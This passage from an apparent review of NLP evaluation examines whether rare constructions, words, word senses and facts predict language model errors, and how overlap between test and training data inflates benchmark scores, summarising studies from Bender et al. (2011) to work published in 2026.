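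*Parser Evaluation over Local and Non-Local Deep Dependencies in a Large Corpus* (Bender, Flickinger and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to ten phenomena, with 100 Wikipedia sentences for each, and tested seven parsers. The most common phenomenon, found in 5.2% of sentences, was a verb form acting as a noun ("accessing the website returned a copy"). The rarest, at 0.07%, was the pattern in "original copies are very hard to find", where "original copies" is the subject of the sentence but also the understood object of "find".

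The five most common phenomena, which each occur in more than 2% of sentences, were also the five easiest, in the same order. The other five don't follow this pattern. The construction in "hard to find", for example, was easier on average than three more common phenomena. The frequencies are rough because they come from an automatic analysis. For one phenomenon, annotators had to look through 1,346 candidates to get 100 good examples.

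One failure resulted from how the training data was labelled rather than from rarity. In "light colored glazes", "light" describes "colored", and "colored" describes "glazes". Six of the seven parsers recovered at most 10% of the links between words like "light" and "colored", though the pattern occurs in 1.2% of sentences. The Penn Treebank labelled expressions such as "gritty-eyed" as single adjectives with no internal structure, so a parser trained on those labels couldn't have learned the link from any number of examples.

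### Sentences that look alike

A construction that was rare in those parsers' training data may appear many times in the far larger training data of a large language model. Newer tests usually check whether a model interprets a construction correctly.

"He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" have the same sequence of subject, verb, object and adjective. The hammering made the metal flat, but buying the apples did not make them fresh. Linguists call the first sentence a *resultative* because its adjective describes the result of the action, and the second a *depictive* because its adjective describes the object's state during the action.

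In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence and a statement about it, such as "The hammering caused the metal to become flat," and asked whether the statement followed from the sentence or contradicted it. They wrote 435 items for eight constructions, including the resultative, often with unusual verbs ("I brushed my hair smooth"). Another 99 items used five other constructions, including the depictive, that each share a grammatical form with one of the eight but have a different meaning.

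| | Eight original constructions | Five look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| o1-preview | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The set has only 99 items, but the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4o's score of 0.58 extends about 10 points either side, so chance can't explain a 30-point fall. GPT-4o denied that the apples were fresh before the speaker bought them. Adding three solved examples of the original constructions to the prompt raised its score on those constructions to 0.96, but its score on the look-alikes stayed at 0.57.

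The human scores are less reliable. They measure how often a second annotator, who was one of the researchers, agreed with the original labels. For the eight original constructions, the researchers also revised the statements until agreement reached 90%. They did not revise the look-alikes after measuring agreement, and the human score there, 0.83, is still far above any model's.

It is less clear that rarity caused the fall. Scivetti and colleagues assumed that the look-alikes were less common but didn't count them, because no suitable labelled corpus exists. Their examples include "They're listening to the same podcast" and "I use a mouse with my left hand", which are ordinary English. The eight original constructions include "let alone", which is rare, yet GPT-4o got at least 88% of the items right on each of the eight with the best prompt. Confusion is a better explanation than rarity,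 because the models seem to have given a sentence the meaning its form usually has, even where its words require a different one.

GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on the 99 look-alikes, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

### Learning a construction without seeing it

The strongest evidence against a simple link between rarity and failure comes from experiments that controlled what a model read. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) examines phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the usual order is "five beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald trained small language models from scratch on 100 million words, meant to match the amount of language a person meets while growing up. The construction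 occurred in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in this training text, or 0.02%.

They tested the models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that weren't in the training data. Each sentence had four altered versions, one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and three with a word missing. For each version they calculated

score = (1/n) log [p_M(phrase | preceding words) / p_U(phrase)]

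where n is the length of the phrase, p_M is the model's probability for it, and p_U is the probability it would have if each word depended only on its own frequency. Dividing by p_U prevents a phrase from scoring badly just because it contains rare words. A model passed an item only if the correct version scored higher than all four altered ones.

The models passed about 70% of the items. Misra and Mahowald then deleted all 2,448 examples of the construction from the training data and trained new models, which still passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent, each with a 50% chance of success. But all four comparisons involve the same correct sentence, which would rank first one time in five if the five scores were random. So 20% is a fairer baseline, and 47% is well above that too.

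The search could have missed some examples of the construction, although in a hand check it found 17 out of 18. To see whether a few hundred stray examples would teach a model a word order, the researchers also replaced 300 of the examples in the original training data with an impossible order. The results hardly changed. In another experiment, they replaced every example with an impossible order such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed only 37% of the tests of the order they had seen, so they learned it less well than other models learned "a beautiful five days" without seeing it.

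The models evidently learned from related constructions. "A few days" also combines "a" with a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way" treats a plural amount as singular. Together these patterns occurred in 62,744 utterances, about 26 times as many as the construction. When Misra and Mahowald removed such patterns along with the construction, the construction's probability in the test sentences fell by an average of 36.5%. Removing random text lowered it less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though they look the most similar to the construction.

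Direct examples still raised accuracy from 47% to 70%. Models also generally learned more from 1,224 examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from 1,224 with a narrower range. The experiment tested only the construction's form, not whether the models knew what "a beautiful five days" means.

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested both form and meaning. They trained the same kind of model on the same collection, in which "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times. Unlike "and", "let alone" can't join two full clauses, can't appear in a phrase like "it is the red box let alone the blue box that…", and normally needs a negative earlier in the sentence. A model passed if breaking a restriction lowered the score it gave the sentence more with "let alone" than with "and", in both possible orders of the two objects. Chance was 25%, and the models scored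 88%, 97% and 99% on these three restrictions. New models trained without the sentences containing "let alone" or one of three related expressions still scored between 92% and 98%.

The meaning test used sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses," which implies that the black sunglasses cost more. The models passed 4.9% of the time, where chance was again 25%. A model can score below chance if it favours one colour regardless of order, because it then gets only one of the two orders right. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same items, but in a multiple-choice version whose instructions named the construction and told the model to consider its meaning.

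### Tests that confirm too much

Models may pass some tests of form without knowing the construction. *Unpacking Let Alone* also describes models trained on text with no sentences containing "let" or "alone", which still passed 63% of the items on the need for a negative. The researchers suspect that "and" fits slightly badly into negative sentences, which would help a model pass without knowing "let alone". The same models scored 0% and 8% on the other two restrictions, so those tests are more convincing.

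In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) tested a language model, Pythia-1.4B, for grammatical constructions that don't exist. They collected 100 sentences for each of five familiar patterns, such as the passive, and used a clustering program to divide each set into two groups based on the model's internal activity. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the same activity. Its F1 scores were 0.93 to 0.99, higher than the 0.79 to 0.93 it achieved for the five real patterns. Yet Dunn and Eida could find no grammatical difference between the groups. For example, one group contained "You can change the color of a control" and the other "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas."

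The researchers conclude that the model has learned constructions unknown to people and that tests of this kind have a confirmation bias. The evidence for the bias is much better. The clustering program splits the sentences with a flat boundary, and the classifier also uses one to separate them, so the classifier's success follows largely from the method. This result is little evidence of what the model knows about grammar, but it shows that a classifier's ability to separate two groups of sentences is poor evidence that they are two constructions.

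They also gave GPT-4 an invented name, such as "the Reverted Focus construction", with one example and six sentences that all had the same pattern, and asked it to pick the three that were instances. The same sentences ended up together 90% to 95% of the time. Random sorting would also score above 90% if the percentages include pairs that came up only once, because those pairs can't be inconsistent. Most pairs that come up at all will come up only once, since each set of six contains 15 pairs, so 100 prompts produce 1,500 pairings spread over 4,950 possible pairs.

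The bias makes models look better at rare constructions than they are, so it can't explain failures such as those on the look-alikes. It mainly affects tests of whether a model can tell two kinds of sentence apart. Misra and Mahowald's result is less vulnerable, because the impossible word orders in their experiment could have done equally well but didn't. Tests of meaning are also less vulnerable, since a model can tell two kinds of sentence apart without drawing the right inference from either.

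Dunn and Eida raise another problem that no control can solve. Linguists test for constructions they already know, usually from their own variety of English. What looks like a model's error could be normal grammar in Nigerian or Indian English, and a model could fail on a construction nobody has thought to test.

### When does rarity predict failure?

The failure on the meaning of "let alone" might have come from the test itself, because nothing about red and black sunglasses suggests which pair costs more. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, therefore wrote new items with an obvious scale, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." They tested this expression and three relatives, "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", on 36 models. For each sentence they calculated

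Δ = log p(lifting the tiny rock is easier) − log p(lifting the tiny rock is harder)

where both probabilities depend on the sentence the model has just read. Any decent model should prefer "easier" because it knows about rocks. So they calculated Δ again with "or" in place of "let alone", and a model passed only if "let alone" made the preference stronger.

A few models with 400 million parameters or more, which is small by current standards, scored over 90% on both grammar and meaning. Smaller models generally scored at or below chance on meaning, however much text they were trained on, and every model trained on a human-scale amount of text failed. Copies of Pythia-12B saved throughout its training show that it learned the grammar early and the meaning much later. By the end, it could often follow the construction even when the meaning contradicted common sense. For example, given "I couldn't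 lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", it was more likely to accept that the tiny rock was harder to lift.

Relative frequency can't explain why the small-corpus models failed, because "let alone" is about equally rare in their training text and in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. It occurs fewer than 300 times in their 100 million words, or fewer than 3,000 times per billion, and about 2,900 times per billion tokens in the Pile. At the Pile's rate, a trillion tokens of training text would contain it about 2.9 million times. A construction can therefore be too rare to be tested much in a benchmark and still have plenty of training examples. But the number of examples isn't all that matters. When Scivetti and colleagues analysed model size and amount of training text together, only size had a clear effect.

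Models can also do worse on a construction when the same words are often used in other ways. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, hid one word of an expression and measured how much probability a model gave to it. Their best model trained on 100 million words gave about 94% to the words of "let alone", but only 62% to "much" and 52% to "less" in "much less". Its training data contained "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the 765 were the construction. The rest were ordinary comparisons such as "John worked much less than Mary", so a prediction based on word counts alone would have been the opposite of the actual result.

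The same model did well on an abstract pattern and badly on idioms. In phrases like "day upon day", where the same noun appears twice, it gave the hidden noun an average probability of 81%, even though Rozner and colleagues used only phrases absent from its training data. But its probabilities barely distinguished figurative uses of expressions like "keep your nose clean" from literal ones, ranking a figurative use above a literal one 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa, trained on about 300 times as much text, scored 69%. A model can work out "day upon day" from similar phrases, but it needs examples of an idiom to learn what the idiom means.

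Training methods can matter just as much. Another model, trained on no more than 100 million words, gave the words of "let alone" a probability of less than 4%.

Rarity is therefore a good predictor of model errors when a construction has no similar, more common constructions to learn from, when its meaning doesn't follow from its parts, or when its words usually mean something else. It doesn't predict errors well for a construction like "a beautiful five days", whose form a model can largely infer from more common phrases. A researcher who chose test constructions by rarity alone would include many that models already handle well and leave out everyday sentences like "They're listening to the same podcast", which belong to a group that GPT-4o got wrong about 40% of the time.

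## What do tests of rare words, meanings and names show?

A model can infer the form of "a beautiful five days" from more common phrases, but it can't infer what a quince is from other fruit. Words such as "quince" and "codeine" occur only two or three times in a 100-million-word collection of books, encyclopedia articles and conversations that researchers use to train small language models. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, tested whether such models can use rare words correctly. Their method had four steps:

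1. They counted how often each noun and verb occurred in a model's training text, and sorted the words into groups, from those seen once to those seen at least 512 times.
2. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote a sentence for each word.
3. They paired sentences whose words came from the same group, and swapped the words. "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" became "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea".
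4. They credited the small model when it gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%.

A single training sentence may not reveal what a word means, in which case no model could pass. To exclude such items, the researchers replaced the word with an invented one, "blick", and showed Llama one training sentence that contained it. Llama then had to say which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept a pair only if Llama succeeded for both words, whichever order the choices came in.

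Two more tests applied the same method to grammar. One swapped forms of a word ("He couldn't sleeping last night"), and the other broke agreement ("The strategists analyzes"). Algayres and colleagues ran all three tests on eight model designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. All 16 models had fewer than 200 million parameters.

| Test | Fall from most common to rarest words, 10 million training words | The same, 100 million training words |
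|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Form of the word | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Overall | 20.8 | 16.3 |

Accuracy on words seen once was still above chance on average, so the models learned something from a single example.

The models also differed more on rare words. Among models trained on 100 million words, the overall gap between the best and worst was 2.1 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common ones. On the test of meaning, it was 3.8 times as wide. With 10 million training words, the overall ratio was 1.3. A test made of common words will therefore make these models look more alike than they are.

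BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs that Newman and colleagues drew on, mostly tests common words. Algayres and colleagues report that in about two thirds of its 67,000 pairs, the rarest relevant word occurs at least 512 times in the 100-million-word collection. In only 1.4% of pairs does it occur fewer than eight times. BLiMP and LongTail-Swap can also rank models differently. The researchers trained one model that processed text as whole words and another that processed it letter by letter. With 100 million training words, the whole-word model scored higher on BLiMP (73.8% to 72.1%), while the letter-by-letter model scored higher on LongTail-Swap (85.7% to 79.6%). Word frequency may not explain the whole reversal, because the two tests cover different kinds of grammar and BLiMP doesn't test word meaning directly.

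### Rare words in an old test

*Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (White and Arase, 2026) puts rare words into BLiMP and leaves the rest unchanged. It uses a program to replace nouns, verbs and adjectives with words of a chosen frequency. In one original item, a model should prefer "Irene hired that man" to "Irene hired those man". In the new version, it should prefer "Irene revitalized that procurator" to "Irene revitalized those procurator". White and Arase called the result FreqBLiMP and tested four models on it.

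| Words in the test | Occurrences per billion words | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | mostly common | 80.4% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Common replacements | 4,000–100,000 | 73.8% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Rare replacements | 160–1,000 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Very rare replacements | 16–100 | 71.9% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 74.9% |

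Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.9 points lower on the items with very rare words than on the original items. Replacing the original words with common ones had already lowered its score by 7.2 points, and using very rare words instead lowered it by only another 1.7. Without the common-word version, readers could easily have attributed the whole drop to rarity.

White and Arase think the swapping itself lowers scores because it makes sentences less natural. A program that picks words by frequency and part of speech will produce people who revitalize procurators, and it will do so with common words too. They also measured the model's preference as

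margin = log p(correct sentence) − log p(incorrect sentence)

As the words got rarer, the probability of both sentences fell steeply, but the margin between them barely changed. Both sentences usually contain the same rare word or two forms of it, so most of the effect of its low probability cancels out in the margin.

The effect varied between constructions. Average accuracy was 3.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones on agreement between words like "that" and their nouns, and 3.5 points lower on which verbs can take which objects. It was 2.8 points higher on a group of items that includes the contrast between "He is tough to work with" and the ungrammatical "He is likely to work with". White and Arase suggest that models may rely more on grammar on these items when the words give fewer clues to the meaning.

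### Why rare words hurt one set of models more

The two studies seem to disagree even though they tested similarly rare words. A word that occurs once in 100 million words has a frequency of 10 per billion, close to White and Arase's very rare words. One that occurs 512 times has a frequency of about 5,000 per billion, which is within their common range. The small models lost 7.9 points on agreement across this range, while the four larger models lost between 0.4 and 2.2 points on FreqBLiMP as a whole.

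Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of training text. Even a word that occurs only 16 times per billion words will appear about 16,000 times in a trillion. White and Arase's models are also at least five times the size of the small ones, and neither study separates the effect of size from that of data. The results for White and Arase's three Llama models don't suggest that size matters much once a model has a billion parameters, since the smallest did slightly better than the other two.

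Algayres and colleagues found that more training text can also help, even when the word itself isn't repeated. Models trained on 100 million words handled words they had seen once better than models trained on 10 million words did, even though a word that occurs once in the larger collection is typically rarer in English. Presumably, a model that knows more about the surrounding words can learn more from one example. The exception was the whole-word model trained on 100 million words, which scored no better than chance on the meanings of words it had seen once, although it had done better with 10 million. The researchers suspect that a small model with more to learn forgets what it saw only once.

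The tests also differ in what they measure. A model can reject "those procurator" without knowing what a procurator is, because the same rule applies to thousands of other nouns and the missing "-s" is easy to see. But it needs to know something about cats and boats to prefer a sentence about a sleeping cat to one about a sleeping boat. With the smaller training set, the small models' fall on meaning was 2.5 times their fall on agreement, and with the larger set it was 3.7 times. FreqBLiMP provides good evidence that large models can apply grammar to rare words, but little evidence about whether they know what those words mean.

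### Rare meanings of common words

A common word can also have a rare meaning. In the standard tests, a system must choose among a word's dictionary senses, and always picking the most frequent sense gets about two thirds of the answers right. *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2020) therefore reported separate F1 scores for the most frequent senses and for all others, on five English test sets combined.

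Most systems of that time learned from SemCor, a collection of 226,036 labelled examples. Two senses of "plant" account for 90% of the word's occurrences in SemCor, and half of its ten senses don't occur there. A standard classifier built on BERT scored 73.7 overall, with 94.9 on the most frequent senses and 37.0 on the rest.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer's own system also used the dictionary's definitions. It converted the word in its sentence and each definition into lists of numbers, then chose the definition whose numbers matched the word's best, so it could choose senses that had no labelled examples. Compared with BERT, its score rose to 52.6 on less frequent senses and slipped to 94.1 on the most frequent ones. Its overall score was 79.0, and the improvement came entirely from less frequent senses.

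They also trained a "balanced" version, which scored 57.0 on less frequent senses and 89.5 on the most frequent. Since the most frequent senses make up about 64% of the test, its overall score would be roughly 78. A developer who looked only at the aggregate score would reject this version.

By 2022, the best systems scored above 80, which researchers often treated as the human level. *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Maru, Conia and colleagues, 2022) examined seven of them. The best, ESCHER, scored 80.7 on the standard test but 55.2 on the 2,525 items whose answer was not the first sense in the dictionary. Given a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind", it chose the literal sense of "wind" as moving air.

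Giving every sense equal weight reveals little of this failure. ESCHER's score fell only from 80.7 to 76.4, because that average still includes all the first senses and words with only one meaning. The failure was much clearer when Maru and colleagues scored the less common senses separately.

All seven systems missed the same 541 items. On those items they chose the dictionary's first sense between 63% and 80% of the time, although it was right only 2% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test or the dictionary. When an expert checked 500 of these items, 17.8% had a wrong label and another 14.2% used the word in a sense missing from the dictionary. Among the other test items, the figures were 7.0% and 6.1%. The old test's scores on unusual senses therefore probably understated the systems' ability somewhat.

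Maru and colleagues corrected the old test and wrote a new one, 42D, with texts from 42 subject areas. The right answer to each of its 370 items is a sense that never occurs in SemCor and isn't listed first in the dictionary. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues later gave both tests to language models, including GPT-4o, in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025).

| System | Corrected standard test | 42D |
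|---|---|---|
| ARES (2020) | 79.0 | 37.8 |
| Blevins and Zettlemoyer's system (2020) | 79.5 | 47.8 |
| ESCHER (2021) | 81.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 82.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o scored only 0.7 points higher than ESCHER on the standard test, but nearly 23 points higher on 42D. The standard test did not show this very large improvement, or the difference between two of the older systems, which were half a point apart on that test and ten points apart on 42D. With 370 items, the margin of error on each 42D score is about 4 or 5 points, so chance can't explain either of the 42D gaps.

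Some of GPT-4o's advantage comes from how Maru and colleagues chose rare senses, which was to take those missing from SemCor, ESCHER's training data. GPT-4o was trained on far more text, in which many of those senses may be common. SemCor's texts also come from the Brown Corpus of 1961, so some senses missing from SemCor may be ordinary now. The result is therefore better evidence that large models have overcome the limits of one small training set than that they handle senses that are rare everywhere.

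GPT-4o scored 45.6 on another set, which contains only items that all seven older systems had failed. The older systems therefore scored zero on it, and any new system with different weaknesses would score higher, so the set doesn't allow a fair comparison between GPT-4o and them. GPT-4o's score does show that the items remain hard.

Meconi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o might have memorised the answers to published tests by testing it on sentences they had newly collected from news sources and labelled. It scored 84.3, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. A human expert still did better than GPT-4o on a sample of the standard test. Some of the model's errors came from confusing closely related definitions, as when it took "men" in "five men and women" to mean human beings in general. When models instead explained a word in their own words, up to 98% of the explanations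 were correct.

Current language models can score even higher on the standard test. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) describes systems that score in the mid-80s with careful prompting or extra training. Navigli concludes that language models now match specialised systems but still often misclassify less common senses, and that machine translation is still biased against those senses.

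Extra training examples for rare senses can help, but they can also lower the score on the standard test. Maru and colleagues used a program to write one example for each sense and added these to ESCHER's training data. Its score on 42D rose from 54.1 to 60.5, while its score on the corrected standard test fell from 81.6 to 80.0. As with Blevins and Zettlemoyer's balanced version, the lower standard score gives developers a reason not to make the change.

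### Rare facts

Names raise a further problem because answering a question about a person or place usually requires knowing a fact as well. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how the number of relevant documents in a model's training data affects its answers. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, since only a third of the 300 such documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

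The relationship was still strong. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To check whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for several hundred questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

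Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to know rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. They extended that line and estimated that matching people, or a strong system trained for the task, would take more than 10^18 parameters, about six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has.

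This is a poor forecast of how accurate current models are on rare facts. The line fits models that differ in size by a factor of about 300, and the extrapolation goes millions of times further. It also assumes that only size changes, but developers have since changed training data and methods too. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller figure, 10^15, as an example. A safer conclusion is that making that kind of model larger improved its accuracy on rare facts very slowly.

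Collecting more text of the same kind may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them. The rank correlations between the collections were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the facts ranked in the same order in both.

PopQA tests the same problem with about 14,000 questions and a simpler measure of popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) took random facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used templates to turn them into questions. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They made PopQA because popular subjects dominated existing question sets, including Natural Questions, whose filters favour common queries.

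GPT-3 answered 35% of the PopQA questions correctly, ten points more than the much smaller GPT-Neo 20B. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19% and GPT-Neo 16%. The larger model's advantage was mostly on popular subjects, and it would have looked bigger on a benchmark with only those. The 19% may also overstate what GPT-3 knew about obscure subjects, because models can guess some answers, such as a person's nationality from their name.

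Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, say that larger models help a lot with rare facts. The findings differ less than they seem to, because in both papers the gains were far too small to make models reliable on rare facts.

Current models almost certainly know more rare facts than GPT-3 did, but there is little published evidence of how many more. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge, and it describes those failures as "poorly characterized". The percentages from 2022 are therefore not a reliable guide to how current models perform.

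### Not knowing a fact and not understanding a name

A model that gets an obscure poet's birthplace wrong may simply lack the knowledge, having never learned where she was born. It could also be failing to process language, if it handles unfamiliar names badly even in a text that gives her birthplace. A good way to tell these apart is to give the model her birthplace and see whether it still answers wrongly.

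Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia passage in front of each question. Accuracy on rare facts rose enormously, and the earlier pattern reversed: models did slightly better on questions with few relevant documents, as people did. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the articles shorter. The models had evidently been failing because they didn't know the facts, since they could read about an obscure person as well as about a famous one.

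In practice, a system must first find the relevant passage. When a simple search program supplied three paragraphs from Wikipedia, accuracy still improved most on rare facts, though the program was slightly worse at finding passages about those facts. Mallen and colleagues found that, with one retrieved paragraph, a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse, because a misleading paragraph could lead them to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been correct.

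*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) tested processing more directly. Models were given facts in a fixed format, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing", and asked for a sentence in English, Spanish or Italian, so they did not need to know the facts already. About two thirds of the items concerned little-known subjects, which had few entries in Wikidata and a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages.

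The researchers conclude that models are biased against rare names, but the effects are small. In English, the three larger models scored 0.03 or 0.04 lower on rare names by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a sentence with that of a reference. In Spanish and Italian the difference was at most 0.02, and in one case the rare names scored higher. Rare names also often scored higher on measures that count shared words. The researchers also quote an error about a very famous person: given that Karl Marx was stateless, a model wrote in Italian that he was "apathetic" toward citizenship.

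The perplexity results are also mixed. Perplexity was higher for rare names in Llama and Qwen, but lower in Gemma, Google's open model. Higher perplexity would be only weak evidence of a processing failure, because an unfamiliar name is harder to predict even for a model that copies it perfectly. Similarly, rare words in FreqBLiMP lowered the probability of a sentence but had little effect on grammar results. All the models in TailNLG had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may show an even smaller difference.

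Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem for smaller models, which also have more trouble using information they receive. When Algayres and colleagues put a training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence, accuracy on word meaning rose by an average of only 5 points for the rarest groups of words. Most of the fall of around 30 points remained, even though Llama-3.1-405B had solved every one of these items from a single sentence.

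Navigli describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers replaced the target word with an invented one so that a model had to choose the right definition from context alone. GPT-4 got about 56% right, compared with about 70% on an ordinary multiple-choice test, and smaller models scored below 40%. This suggests that models rely partly on what they learned about a word in training. It isn't clear how much of the drop is a defect, since people would also lose a useful clue.

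Some tests mix the two kinds of failure. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was 21% worse at identifying false statements when they were rare. But the paper counts a statement as rare if a language model gives it a low probability, which may happen because the fact is unfamiliar, a name is unfamiliar or the wording is odd. *CoLoTa* (2025) points out that most research on rare knowledge tests memory for facts, and instead offers questions that require common-sense reasoning about obscure people and things.

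Whether a model answers from memory or from a supplied passage affects which way a coverage gap distorts its score. Suppose a model must answer a quiz from memory, and facts with about ten relevant documents make up 30% of users' questions but 10% of the quiz, while all other questions concern facts with about 10,000. With BLOOM's accuracies of 25% on the rarer facts and 55% on the others, the quiz overstates accuracy in use by 0.2 × 30, or 6 points. If the test supplies a passage with each question, the same gap slightly understates accuracy, because questions about rare facts are then easier. If users' systems can search the web but the test forbids it, a low score on rare facts may be a very poor guide to the answers users get.

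## How much of a good score comes from test items that resemble the training data?

A model that answers a quiz from memory does best on facts that its training text repeats often. Any benchmark can give a similar advantage if its test items resemble the training items, and the usual way of making a test set almost guarantees that many will. Researchers divide one collection at random, which puts the same frequent cases on both sides. If phenomenon k makes up a share p_k of the collection, the chance that a random test item belongs to a phenomenon absent from n training items is

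Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

The sum stays small because (1 − p_k)^n is practically zero for a frequent phenomenon and p_k is tiny for a very rare one. In the imaginary language with 100,000 word types that follows Zipf's law exactly, a training set of a million tokens would miss about 19% of the types. Those types would make up only 2.4% of the tokens in a random test set, so a system that failed on every unseen word could still score 97.6%.

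Words cluster in documents, and a random split by sentence tends to spread each cluster across the training and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) point out in *We need to talk about standard splits* that in the usual division of the Wall Street Journal text, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the test set. Suppose a word occurs in 15 sentences of one document and nowhere else. If researchers assign whole documents to training or test, a system tested on the word will never have seen it. If they instead assign each sentence at random, with 80% going to training, the chance that a test sentence containing the word has none of the other 14 in training is 0.2^14, or about one in six billion.

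### Questions with a near-copy in training

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how much the test data resembled the training data in three sets of factual questions, including a version of Natural Questions. All three had random splits, and none had exact duplicates. But between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training data. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each set and found that 28% to 34% had a training question with the same meaning and the same answer. Most of these pairs differed by only a word or two. In one pair, both questions asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but the test question named the band Pink Floyd and the training question called *The Wall* a movie.

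Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each kind of question. Fusion-in-Decoder, the best of them, looks up 100 passages from Wikipedia before it answers. T5-11B and BART are language models that answer from memory. The lookup program finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. These are the percentages correct on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
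|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART scored no better overall than a program that can only copy answers from the training data. Questions repeated from the training data made up 32.5% of the test but contributed about 22 of BART's 26.5 points, or 83%. They contributed only 45% of Fusion-in-Decoder's score. T5-11B did best on repeated questions but was far behind Fusion-in-Decoder on new ones.

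Memorisation explains only part of the fall from left to right. Lewis and colleagues expect common answers, such as countries and public figures, to occur less often among the questions with new answers. Those questions are therefore probably harder anyway, which may partly explain why even a system with access to Wikipedia did much worse on them.

People often ask the same questions, so repetition is not necessarily a flaw in the sample. If users repeat the training questions as often as the test does, 51.4% is the right estimate of the accuracy they will get, but it is a bad estimate of accuracy on new questions, which is what people usually mean by generalisation. Natural Questions probably has more repetition than ordinary searches, because its makers kept only queries that several users had issued within a short period.

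### Fixed and random splits

Many older benchmarks have used one fixed split for decades. Researchers keep testing on the same items and mostly publish when the score goes up, so the field can gradually adapt to the quirks of one test set. Gorman and Bedrick checked this with programs that label parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal. They got six published programs to run, and on the standard split the six ranked in the published order. They then retrained and tested all six on 20 random splits.

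Most of the ranking held up on random splits, but the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, did not. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger beat LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. It was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits. On OntoNotes, a relabelled version of much of the same text, it was significantly better on none of the 20 and did worse than LAPOS on 14.

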